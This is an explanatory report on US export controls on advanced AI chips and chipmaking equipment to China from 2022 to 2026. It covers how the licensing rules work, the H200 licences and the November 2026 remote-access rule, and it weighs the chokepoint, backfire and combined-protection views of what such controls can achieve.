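# Export controls on advanced chips to China, and their limits against theft and cyberattack

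## What the export controls restrict, and how they work

An export control is a law that forbids sending listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without a government licence. The United States has long had such laws for weapons and for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 it has applied them broadly to artificial intelligence (AI), requiring exporters to get a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the machines that make them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the controls are meant to keep the American lead in chips and computing and to slow China's development of rival capabilities, including in defence and intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules.

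Technology also crosses borders without a sale. Spies steal files, engineers change employers, and customers can copy an AI model by collecting its answers. Laws on foreign investment and computer security address some of this, and analysts disagree about how much controls on goods achieve without those laws. Much of that disagreement is about exactly what the rules cover.

### Chips, memory and the machines behind them

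A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and training it means repeatedly adjusting those numbers to improve its output. Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built for video game graphics, suit it well because they can do many of these calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs the GPUs that most AI developers want. Developers connect thousands of them for a single training run and need more to run the finished model for users, which they call inference.

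Older chips can do the same calculations, but the developer needs more chips, electricity and time, and moving data between chips offsets part of the gain from adding more. A country without the best chips can therefore still get computing power, but it pays more for it.

A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it too slowly, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. The Congressional Research Service notes that some experts see HBM as a key choke point for China's own AI chips, including the Ascend series from the telecoms company Huawei.

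Nvidia owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, the largest foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry prints the circuits by lithography, in which a machine projects a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch the pattern and deposit new material, and the cycle repeats for each layer. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres for their finest work. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres and print much finer patterns. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government does not let it sell them to China. A factory that has only DUV machines can still make fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but this technique, called multi-patterning, adds steps and spoils more chips. The industry labels each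 generation of manufacturing, or "node", with a number of nanometres. Smaller numbers mean newer nodes, though the numbers stopped being real measurements long ago.

American companies are strong in most of the remaining steps. Applied Materials and Lam Research build etching and deposition machines, and Cadence and Synopsys sell the electronic design automation (EDA) software engineers use to lay out chips. Hardly any advanced factory runs without American tools, which gives the US government leverage even over chips that never enter the United States.

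### How a licence requirement works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to regulate exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfers", in which an item changes hands or purpose within a single foreign country. Before shipping anything, a seller has to work out whether the item, the buyer or the intended use requires a licence.

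BIS keeps a Commerce Control List that gives each controlled product a code. Advanced AI chips are under 3A090. Whether a product needs a licence depends on its code and its destination. China is in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, and Hong Kong counts as China for these purposes. BIS reviews licence applications under a policy that it publishes in advance. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open.

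A licence can also be required because of who the buyer is. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled items without a licence, and for many of them the requirement covers ordinary American goods. Huawei has been on the list since 2019. Companies can get around the list by moving parts of their business into firms that aren't on it. In November 2020 Huawei sold Honor, its budget smartphone brand, to a consortium backed by the Chinese government, and reportedly transferred some of its research teams and advanced technology to Honor. The Congressional Research Service reports that BIS never listed Honor, so Honor could resume buying American technology.

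In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close part of this gap by extending the list to affiliates, meaning companies at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended the change within weeks, and the suspension now runs to 10 January 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). An ownership test would not have caught Honor anyway, because Huawei had sold it.

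Control by use covers items that would otherwise need no licence. A seller must apply for one if it has "knowledge" that the product will go into, for example, a Chinese supercomputer or a Chinese factory for advanced chips. Knowledge includes being aware that such use is highly probable, and BIS publishes "red flags" that should prompt a seller to investigate further. The knowledge standard still limits a company's liability for what its customers do with the goods.

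The foreign direct product rule has the longest reach of any legal device in the controls. It makes a foreign-made item subject to American law if American technology, software or equipment went into producing it. Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from a foundry in Taiwan. The foundry uses American machines, so it needs a licence from BIS to deliver the chip, even though no American firm is a party to the deal and nothing passes through the United States. BIS first used the rule in this way in 2020, against Huawei, and later extended it to advanced chips in general and to chipmaking equipment.

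Sharing knowledge can also require a licence. If a company in California shows a foreign employee controlled technical information, by handing over a file or explaining it in a meeting, the law treats this as an export to that employee's home country (a "deemed export"). The rule depends on nationality and residence status, so an American citizen or permanent resident needs no licence to see the same file, whatever they intend to do with it.

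These rules all bind the exporter, and they work in advance only on people who intend to comply. A company that wants to stay in business applies to BIS for a licence, and if BIS refuses, it doesn't ship the machine. Thieves don't apply, so officials have no chance to refuse them. An engineer who carries controlled files to a new employer in China has broken export law, and so, on paper, has a hacker who copies them from abroad, but the government can only punish them afterwards, if it finds out and can catch them.

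Punishment can come years after a violation, even when the offender is a well-known American company. Between 2015 and 2021, Cadence sold design software to China's National University of Defense Technology, a military institution on the Entity List. It pleaded guilty in July 2025, and the Congressional Research Service puts the penalties at about $213 million. The penalties may well deter other software firms, but did not get the software back, and someone who has already left for China has much less to lose than Cadence did.

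### The chip rules from 2022 to 2025

The first broad rule came on 7 October 2022 and covered advanced chips, the equipment to make them, and supply to Chinese supercomputers. The chip control applied to products that were fast at arithmetic and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's two leading products, the A100 and the H100, met both conditions. Nvidia then made versions for China, the A800 and H800, with the link speed cut to 400 gigabytes per second. These were legal to sell, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

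BIS responded a year later with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the link speed as a condition and made *total processing performance* (TPP) the main measure. The formula is short:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers used

The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it runs about twice as fast, so its TPP is nearly the same. The formula includes the bit length so that a chip doesn't score higher just by working with shorter, less precise numbers. The strictest category starts at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the chip, so that designers can't avoid the controls by splitting the same computing power among several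 smaller chips.

The H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so the controls now covered it. Nvidia responded with the H20, which performs about 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and has a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a lesser category of control begins. But TPP measures only arithmetic, and the H20 kept plenty of fast memory, so it runs models better than its TPP suggests.

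The 2023 rule also applies to Chinese companies abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips go to an office or data centre in another country. BIS repeated this in guidance of May 2026.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment. BIS also imposed a China-wide control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and added 140 Chinese organisations to the Entity List. Because the new controls applied to foreign production, they affected South Korean companies operating in China as well as American ones.

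The most ambitious version of the controls was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The bureau published it on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 partners could trade chips freely. Most other countries had a cap on the total computing power they could import, with an easier path for approved data centres. China, Russia and others faced a presumption of denial. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. Chip companies and several allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

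A less famous rule from the same week, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, remains in force. It addresses cases like the example above, where a foundry may not know what it is making. The foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise. It can do so, for example, if BIS has vetted the designer or if a trusted packaging firm confirms that the finished product has too few transistors to be a serious AI chip.

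For the rest of 2025, the controls changed alongside the trade talks. The administration required licences for the H20, then in August approved its sale on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. It also imposed a licence requirement on design software and lifted it in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets. The Congressional Research Service reports that some former officials were uneasy about trading security rules for revenue and concessions, which earlier administrations had refused to do.

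### The H200 licences

On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls much further. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips sold to buyers in China if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies. It is an H100 with more and faster memory, so it has the same TPP of about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20. AMD's MI325X also qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900, which suggests that the limits were chosen to fit these products. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, does not qualify.

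Under these conditions, the exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay chip deliveries to American customers or take foundry capacity away from them. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers and keep unauthorised users from accessing the chips remotely.

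The new policy covers only exports from the United States, but TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. The chips must therefore enter the United States, where they are tested and subject to a 25% tariff, before going to China. Taxing them on import also helps legally, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. That ban had raised doubts about the 15% share of H20 sales, and an import tariff conflicts with it less directly.

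Exports stayed small for months. In July, Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, reported that Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department had told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Sales then rose. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors, without giving a reason, that shipments had ended again and that the company's forecast included no more.

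The most likely obstacle is the Chinese government. Washington had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology and has restricted imports. Reuters reported that several big internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. The 600,000 figure is uncertain, because $2.4 billion for that many chips would be $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sales or the count is too high. American law treats chips in Hong Kong as already in China, so if the count is right, only Beijing is still keeping those chips out of the mainland.

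### Renting chips abroad: the rule of November 2026

Until last month, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could rent access to one over a network. BIS had concluded in an advisory opinion of January 2009, and repeated in 2014, that supplying computing power this way is not an export. Only the customer's instructions and the results cross the border. The law firm Wiley sets out this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under the 2023 headquarters rule, a Chinese firm needed a licence to put restricted chips in its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could still rent them in another company's data centre there.

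The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts remote access by attaching a licence requirement to the chips, though it stops short of declaring that renting is exporting. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant" volume of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, another D:5 country or Macau. If the data centre takes on such customers later, the change of use counts as a new event, and the owner or operator must apply for a licence. The Bureau will review applications case by case.

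Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant": more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, in a single data centre or across several that work together as one. Divided by the H100's TPP, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

or roughly 760 chips. With B200s it would be about 330. For comparison, DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which comes to about 2.7 times the threshold.

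The threshold limits how much computing power a customer can use at once, but not for how long. Someone who rented 758 H100s for a year and ran them at 40% of their top speed would get about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations. That is just short of the 10²⁵ at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model is powerful enough to pose systemic risks. A customer can therefore still do serious work below the threshold, but slowly and on a smaller scale than the leading laboratories. The threshold also seems inconsistent with the H200 policy. The 10,000 chips that some Chinese internet companies reportedly received in China provide about thirteen times the computing power at which a foreign company renting out chips now needs a licence.

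Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, which pick products in an online shop or videos on a social network, are exempt. The same GPUs can switch from running a recommender to training a language model within a day, so enforcing the exemption will depend heavily on what operators can learn about their tenants' work. BIS now requires operators to investigate their customers, including who owns them indirectly.

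The second part of the rule now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion in these countries, meaning that chips reach a forbidden user after an apparently lawful sale. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the sales to them are reported. An American cloud company can therefore still build in Malaysia without a licence under this part, but the limit on serving Chinese customers still applies to it.

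Foundries face tighter checks as well. The rule removes some of the ways to overcome the presumption that an advanced chip is restricted when the chip's designer, or the designer's parent company, is based in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. This affects Chinese design firms that work through third countries, and perhaps some others with no connection to China. Under a separate transitional status, foundries may treat certain designers as trustworthy while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers their applications. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for that status to 31 December 2026.

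Finally, the rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, and the control on model weights goes with it.

The rule is an interim final rule, so it applies now while BIS takes comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects arguments over the threshold and how to add up linked sites, and calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. Congress may go further. The House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler that would bring remote access itself under export control law, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Senators have proposed that the Commerce Department track chips after sale, and that the United States compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match its limits on supplying Chinese chipmakers.

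## Three views of what export controls can protect

In January 2026 the US government made it possible for Nvidia to sell its H200 chip in China, and in November it restricted the renting of similar chips abroad. Defenders of the two decisions disagreed more about what a control on goods can do than about the details of the rules.

Several former officials of the Biden and first Trump administrations hold the chokepoint view, which is that chips and chipmaking machines are the best place to hold China back and that the controls will work if the government enforces them. Nvidia and some academic and think-tank critics believe the controls backfire by strengthening the Chinese companies that Washington wants to weaken. Supporters of the combined approach want the controls but think they leave knowledge, money and computer networks open, so China can use theft or investment to get what it can't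 buy. Some of the people below have argued for parts of two of these views.

### Chips and machines as chokepoints

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, set out the original logic of the controls in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published soon after the October 2022 rules. He argued that Chinese civilian buyers are hard to tell from military ones. Under a policy called "military-civil fusion", China tries to make its best commercial technology available to its armed forces. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its Xeon processors to the National University of Defense Technology, the same military institution that bought Cadence's software. Shell companies then bought the processors, and the university used them to build leading supercomputers. Allen concluded that a ban on military use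 works only if it covers the whole country.

Critics pointed out at the time, and Allen accepted, that a ban on chips alone would give Nvidia's Chinese customers to Chinese chip designers. Those designers couldn't win customers before because Nvidia's products were better, and without customers they couldn't pay for better products. Allen replied that the United States had closed the other routes to advanced chips at the same time.

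Each export control blocks a way around the one before it. Suppose a Chinese company can no longer buy Nvidia's best chips. It could design its own, but the leading design software is American. If it uses old or pirated software, it still needs a factory, and the foreign direct product rule stops TSMC and every other advanced foundry from taking the order. A Chinese factory could make the chips, but it would need American machines. China could try to build the machines itself, but it would need American components, which the 2022 rules also restrict.

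Export controls work best on chipmaking machines. Allen pointed out that a factory constantly needs the manufacturer's engineers on site to advise, solve problems and make repairs. A smuggler who got a machine into China would still have to supply all of that. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, made a similar case to a House subcommittee. According to the council's summary of his *Protecting the Foundation* (2025), chipmaking tools are America's "single most decisive leverage point" in the technology competition because China finds them uniquely hard to make. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell are mostly critical of the controls in CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, but they agree that controls can work on equipment that is heavy, produced in small lots and difficult to install.

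Chips are small, and factories make them by the million, so the chokepoint view needs a different argument for them. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, gave one in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released models close to the best American ones at a much lower reported training cost, and many people took this to mean that the controls had failed. Amodei replied that efficiency doesn't make chips less valuable. He imagined that a model costing $1 million to train solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. A new technique that doubles efficiency lets a developer reach 40% for $5 million. In practice, developers keep spending the $10 million and get a better model.

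On these numbers, each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points, so a doubling of efficiency adds

20 × log₁₀(2) ≈ 6 points

If both countries learn the technique, both gain 6 points, and the one that spends ten times as much on computing stays 20 points ahead. But one country might not learn it, and the 20-point lead matters only if the weaker model isn't good enough for users and armies.

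Amodei expected that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He never thought the controls could keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000, worth about $1 billion, and trade on that scale can stay hidden. At the same price, a million chips would cost $20 billion, and he considered even $10 billion hard to hide. So a smuggling case doesn't refute the chokepoint view unless the total number of smuggled chips reaches the hundreds of thousands or more.

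Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, put the same premise to Congress in January 2026. Pottinger (2026) called China's lack of advanced chips and its inability to make them at scale "the central bottleneck" that keeps it from overtaking the United States in AI. He was answering people who think the United States may as well sell chips to China because China's own chip industry is catching up so fast.

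### The condition of enforcement

None of these writers thinks the controls will work without enforcement. Allen ended his 2022 paper with a list of gaps. The rules did not then cover Chinese-owned companies abroad, and he imagined Chinese cloud firms buying 10% more chips than they needed for dozens of foreign data centres and smuggling the surplus home. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the licence requirement to such companies a year later. He also warned that the controls were essentially unilateral, so other countries that make chips and chipmaking machines had to join in, and that Congress had given BIS far too little money to enforce them. He argued that China and Russia would spend heavily on evading the rules because they stood to gain tens of billions of dollars.

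By November 2025 McGuire judged that the controls were working, "but not well enough". His main complaint was that two allies, the Netherlands and Japan, had not fully matched the American limits on advanced Chinese factories, so those factories could still get tools, parts and servicing from them. He wanted to restrict exports of tools capable of advanced production to all of China, because Chinese firms can set up new companies faster than officials can list them. He also wanted to use the foreign direct product rule against suppliers in allied countries until their governments matched the American limits.

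American investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, of passing Nvidia chips to China. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. Two days later, McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, called the affair at least "a massive compliance failure" inside Nvidia and said it showed the risk of leaving enforcement to private companies. One gap he described is that a sale within the United States isn't an export, so a supplier there can sell AI chips without a licence to the American affiliate of a Chinese firm on the Entity List.

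McGuire expected Congress to pass three bills by the end of the year. The AI Overwatch Act would write into law, for at least 18 months, the ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) to China. The MATCH Act would end all sales to China of ASML's immersion DUV machines, the most advanced lithography tools China can still buy. The Chip Security Act would make companies do more to track where their chips are. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reports that he considers these bills insufficient and would require licences worldwide for large chip exports to untrusted buyers and middlemen, stop Chinese companies in the United States from buying or leasing chips, and make sellers check their customers as strictly as banks do under sanctions law.

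David Feith, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council, also defended the controls before the Senate as essential to keeping America's advantages (Feith 2026, in *AI and the American Dream*). People who hold this view see each loophole as a reason to write a better rule. This is reasonable for any single loophole, but it makes the view hard to test unless they say how much leakage would lead them to abandon it. Amodei is unusual in having suggested such a level.

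### What a delay is worth

Most defenders of the controls accept that China will eventually make advanced chips, but think the delay is worth having. Earlier governments had used a "sliding scale", under which America tried to stay a couple of generations ahead and sold China older products as newer ones came out. Three weeks before the October 2022 rules, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that America now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies as basic as advanced logic and memory chips (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). Allen thought that the government would leave its performance limits unchanged while the rest of the world moved on, so the gap would grow by itself. The H200 policy of January 2026 abandoned that plan by raising the limit.

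One reason for wanting a larger lead is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Amodei thought this might let a country turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. The research firm Rhodium Group, in *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), sees this as the central disagreement in the debate. In its account, Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls believe that the United States has a limited time to use its computing advantage, while Huang and others expect AI to go on developing gradually. If Huang's side is right, a lead of a few months would not grow into a lasting one.

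The same people also argue that the controls give American developers time to be careful. In their view, if self-improving AI is dangerous enough that American laboratories should slow down, they can do so only if China slows down too. But developers may use that time to go faster instead, and export law doesn't require them to be careful.

McGuire's argument about encryption is more specific, and only days old. Much of the internet depends on RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, encryption systems based on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. With RSA, for example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but an ordinary computer would take far too long to find the two primes from their product. Engineers have long known that a powerful enough quantum computer could reverse these calculations, and they have designed replacements, called post-quantum cryptography.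 Many operators put off switching because it was expensive and the threat seemed five to ten years away.

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive government systems to switch to new encryption at once, because AI companies had found results that affect the security of some systems now in use. Eight technology companies supported the advice. According to EconoTimes, McGuire argues that American infrastructure will be open to Chinese attack if it still uses the old encryption when China's AI can make the same discoveries. If a Chinese company then publishes the weights of such a model, anyone with enough computing power could use it. A one-year American lead gives the world less than a year for an overhaul it had expected to take a decade, while a two-year lead would leave far fewer systems vulnerable.

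How much the second year helps depends on how fast operators can replace their systems. At a steady pace over ten years, they would protect a tenth of all systems in one year and a fifth in two. If an emergency programme could finish in three years, they would protect a third in one year and two thirds in two. Such a programme would therefore roughly triple the number of systems protected in the extra year, but chip controls do nothing to start one.

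There are other reasons for caution. Adam Segal, also of the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the government said the discoveries were not an "immediate and widespread threat". His *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* (2026) treats the warning as a call to do a tedious job that people have neglected. McGuire's two cases also both assume a longer lead than the six to eight months he described in July, so the controls would have to widen the gap to provide even the shorter one. New encryption also does not protect messages that spies have already recorded. And a way to break a code may take only a few pages to explain. If a hacker or an employee stole it from the laboratory that found it, China wouldn't have to wait for its own models to catch up. Delay is valuable here, but it may depend as much on guarding the laboratories as on controlling chips.

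### The case that controls backfire

Nvidia's objection starts with the customers it has lost. Huang said that the company had gone "from 95% market share to 0%" in China (Fortune, October 2025), though it has since sold some H200s there under licence. Those customers still want to train and run AI, so they buy from Huawei and other Chinese designers, which gives these firms income and experience they used to lack.

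Software makes this more serious. Programmers write AI code for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a set of tools on which the company and its customers have spent billions of dollars. Allen explained in 2022 that a customer who leaves Nvidia has to solve many hard software problems that CUDA already solves. This kept Chinese developers using Nvidia's chips while they could buy them. Once they can't, they have to solve those problems themselves, and afterwards they have much less reason to come back. Huang told investors in May 2025 that the AI race is about "which stack the world runs on", meaning the chips and software together. According to The Stack's *NVIDIA's Huang comes out swinging on US China export controls*, he also warned that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition strengthens them abroad. By his count, about half the world's AI researchers are in China, so tools that become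 standard there could spread to other countries.

Critics also argue that Chinese firms will learn to manage with less. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell expect these firms to find workarounds that are less efficient and less profitable but lead to products "nearly as good" as Western ones, with sales that pay for further research. Their main example in the CSIS paper is Huawei, which seemed finished when it lost access to American technology in 2019. Five years later it was selling a phone with 33 Chinese components and five from elsewhere. They also cite DeepSeek, whose engineers got strong results from limited computing power. Amodei disputes that example, and says that DeepSeek had plenty of chips and simply employed very good engineers.

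A shortage of chips also gives a company a reason to publish its models. A developer that sells access has to run the model for every customer, which takes many chips. If it releases the weights instead, users run the model on their own hardware, and the developer still gains influence and a following. Huang considers open models good for America too, and *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) calls them important to the country's "freedom to innovate". In McGuire's view, publishing weights doesn't free China from the shortage. He points out in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman and McGuire, 2026) that the large Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 is too big for a laptop and has to run on advanced chips, nearly all of them American.

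The controls also cost American companies money. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of H20 chips after the government began to require licences for them in April 2025, and Huang put the Chinese market it could no longer reach at $50 billion, according to Fierce Sensors. Chip companies spend a large part of their income on research, so critics expect lost sales to slow the next generation of products. This argument is weak for Nvidia, whose revenue was soaring even without China, but stronger for makers of chipmaking equipment, since China is still their largest market. Shivakumar and his co-authors add that when American companies sell less in China, they also learn less about what its chip industry is doing.

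Academic critics go further and question the aim of the controls. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, accuses American politicians of being so "fixated on retarding China's digital development" that they have forgotten how America came to lead. Its *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) also takes up Huang's claim that China can make up for weaker chips by joining more of them together. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London institute Chatham House, argues that restricting hardware restricted computing during the Cold War because computing power depended almost entirely on hardware, and that this is less and less true as AI develops. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell add that technology controls were easier to enforce against the Soviet Union because it bought little from America except grain, whereas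 American and Chinese supply chains are now closely linked. China was also once weak even at copying American advances in information technology, but has since become a formidable innovator.

Chinese officials make a political version of the same argument. The foreign ministry regularly accuses the United States of defining national security too broadly and abusing export controls, and says that restrictions will only make China more determined to rely on itself.

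Most of these critics would sell instead. Mark Jamison, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, says a country can use a technological lead by restricting access to the technology or by spreading it so widely that the rest of the world "gets hooked". His *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (2026) notes reports that Beijing may restrict exports of its own best models, and urges America to do the opposite. Huang's first principle, in his Senate statement, is that the world should build its AI on American technology. His second, that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and be able to buy more of them than anyone else, is close to the old sliding scale and far from free trade.

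This alternative depends on Beijing allowing it. If China's government is willing to keep out foreign chips to help its own industry, Chinese designers have a protected market whatever Washington does. The H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland suggest that Beijing is willing. Huang's supporters can reply that years of American restrictions taught Beijing not to trust American suppliers, which may be true, but lifting the restrictions now wouldn't necessarily restore that trust.

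Rhodium Group has put numbers on the choice. Its analysts compared a policy of deals with China, in which Chinese firms rent computing power through large American cloud companies, with one of strict enforcement, in which Washington also withdraws the H200 licences. They then estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese firms could use:

| American policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows fast |
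|---|---|---|
| Deals, with renting through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese production grows at the same rate under either policy, enforcement leaves America further ahead, and the difference is enormous when production grows slowly. But the critics claim that enforcement makes production grow faster. If so, the choice is between deals with slow growth and enforcement with fast growth. The gap is fivefold in both cases, so America would give up the sales without widening its lead. The numbers therefore support the chokepoint view unless the controls cause most of China's progress in chips, and China was already subsidising its chip industry heavily before 2022.

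### Protecting knowledge, money and networks as well

The idea that America should treat trade, investment and theft as one problem is older than the chip controls. Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh argued for it in *China's Technology Transfer Strategy*, a study for the Pentagon's innovation unit that became public in 2018. The study examined the many ways American technology reached China, including venture capital, company purchases, hacking, spying, recruitment programmes and university exchanges. Most of these were legal. Export controls and foreign investment reviews each covered part of the problem, but no one in government was responsible for all of it.

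That August, Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act and a law strengthening the review of foreign investment as parts of the same defence bill. It linked the two, so a technology under export control counts as "critical" when officials review a foreign investor's stake in the company that makes it. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, devoted a chapter of its final report to protecting technology. It recommended controls on chipmaking equipment together with closer screening of investors and better protection for university research.

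By September 2022 this was White House policy. In the speech that called for the largest possible lead, Sullivan listed export controls as one of several ways to protect technology. The others were a new presidential order on foreign investment, plans to address American investment abroad, conditions on chip subsidies and stronger cybersecurity. Two camps can therefore cite him, because he wanted the largest possible lead and the people who wrote the most ambitious chip controls did not expect them to protect technology on their own.

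*The U.S. Strategy to Hinder China's Critical Technologies*, a 2023 paper from the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, calls export controls "only a partial dam". China also gets technology by hacking companies, hiring away their experts and spying on them, and its Ministry of State Security passes stolen trade secrets to agencies, universities and firms. The think tank cites an estimate that economic espionage costs the United States $320 billion a year. By its count, American private investment in China came to about $11 billion a year, of which only about $500 million went into information and communications technology. These figures measure different things, and estimates of the cost of espionage are notoriously rough, but they explain why the think tank worries about espionage as well as trade.

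It also warned that closing the open market may push Beijing towards methods that America finds harder to watch and counter. If so, chip controls without better security could increase theft.

More recent work applies the idea to AI models. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that governments should track advanced chips and protect model weights from theft. In *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University called protecting the trade secrets of leading AI companies "a critical national security interest" and said the government also needs to know what those companies are building. The Atlantic Council, another think tank, would add intelligence and counterintelligence to these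 measures and wants allies to use similar tools.

Hardly anyone disputes that protecting both chips and designs is better than protecting only one. The disagreement with the chokepoint view is over whether China needs both to reach a given capability or can use one in place of the other. If China can either buy chips or steal a finished design, an export control makes the capability no harder to get than stealing the design, and achieves little if theft is easy. If China needs both, a stolen design is of little use without the chips, so tight control of the chips is enough.

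McGuire takes the second position on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. He told Froman that America probably can't stop it completely. But distillation replaces only part of the training, so he would make the rest as hard as possible by cutting Chinese developers off from American computing power. Supporters of the combined approach can fairly reply that someone who steals a finished set of weights skips the training and needs only enough chips to run the model.

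The combined approach also faces an objection about capacity. The American Security Project itself doubted that BIS could enforce so many rules at once, since the number of sanctioned organisations had risen from 900 in 2019 to more than 2,500 in 2022. Enforcing each new measure takes investigators, and some would come from the agencies that already struggle to track the chips. The Project also feared that too much protection would damage the open economy that made America inventive.

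### The questions that divide them

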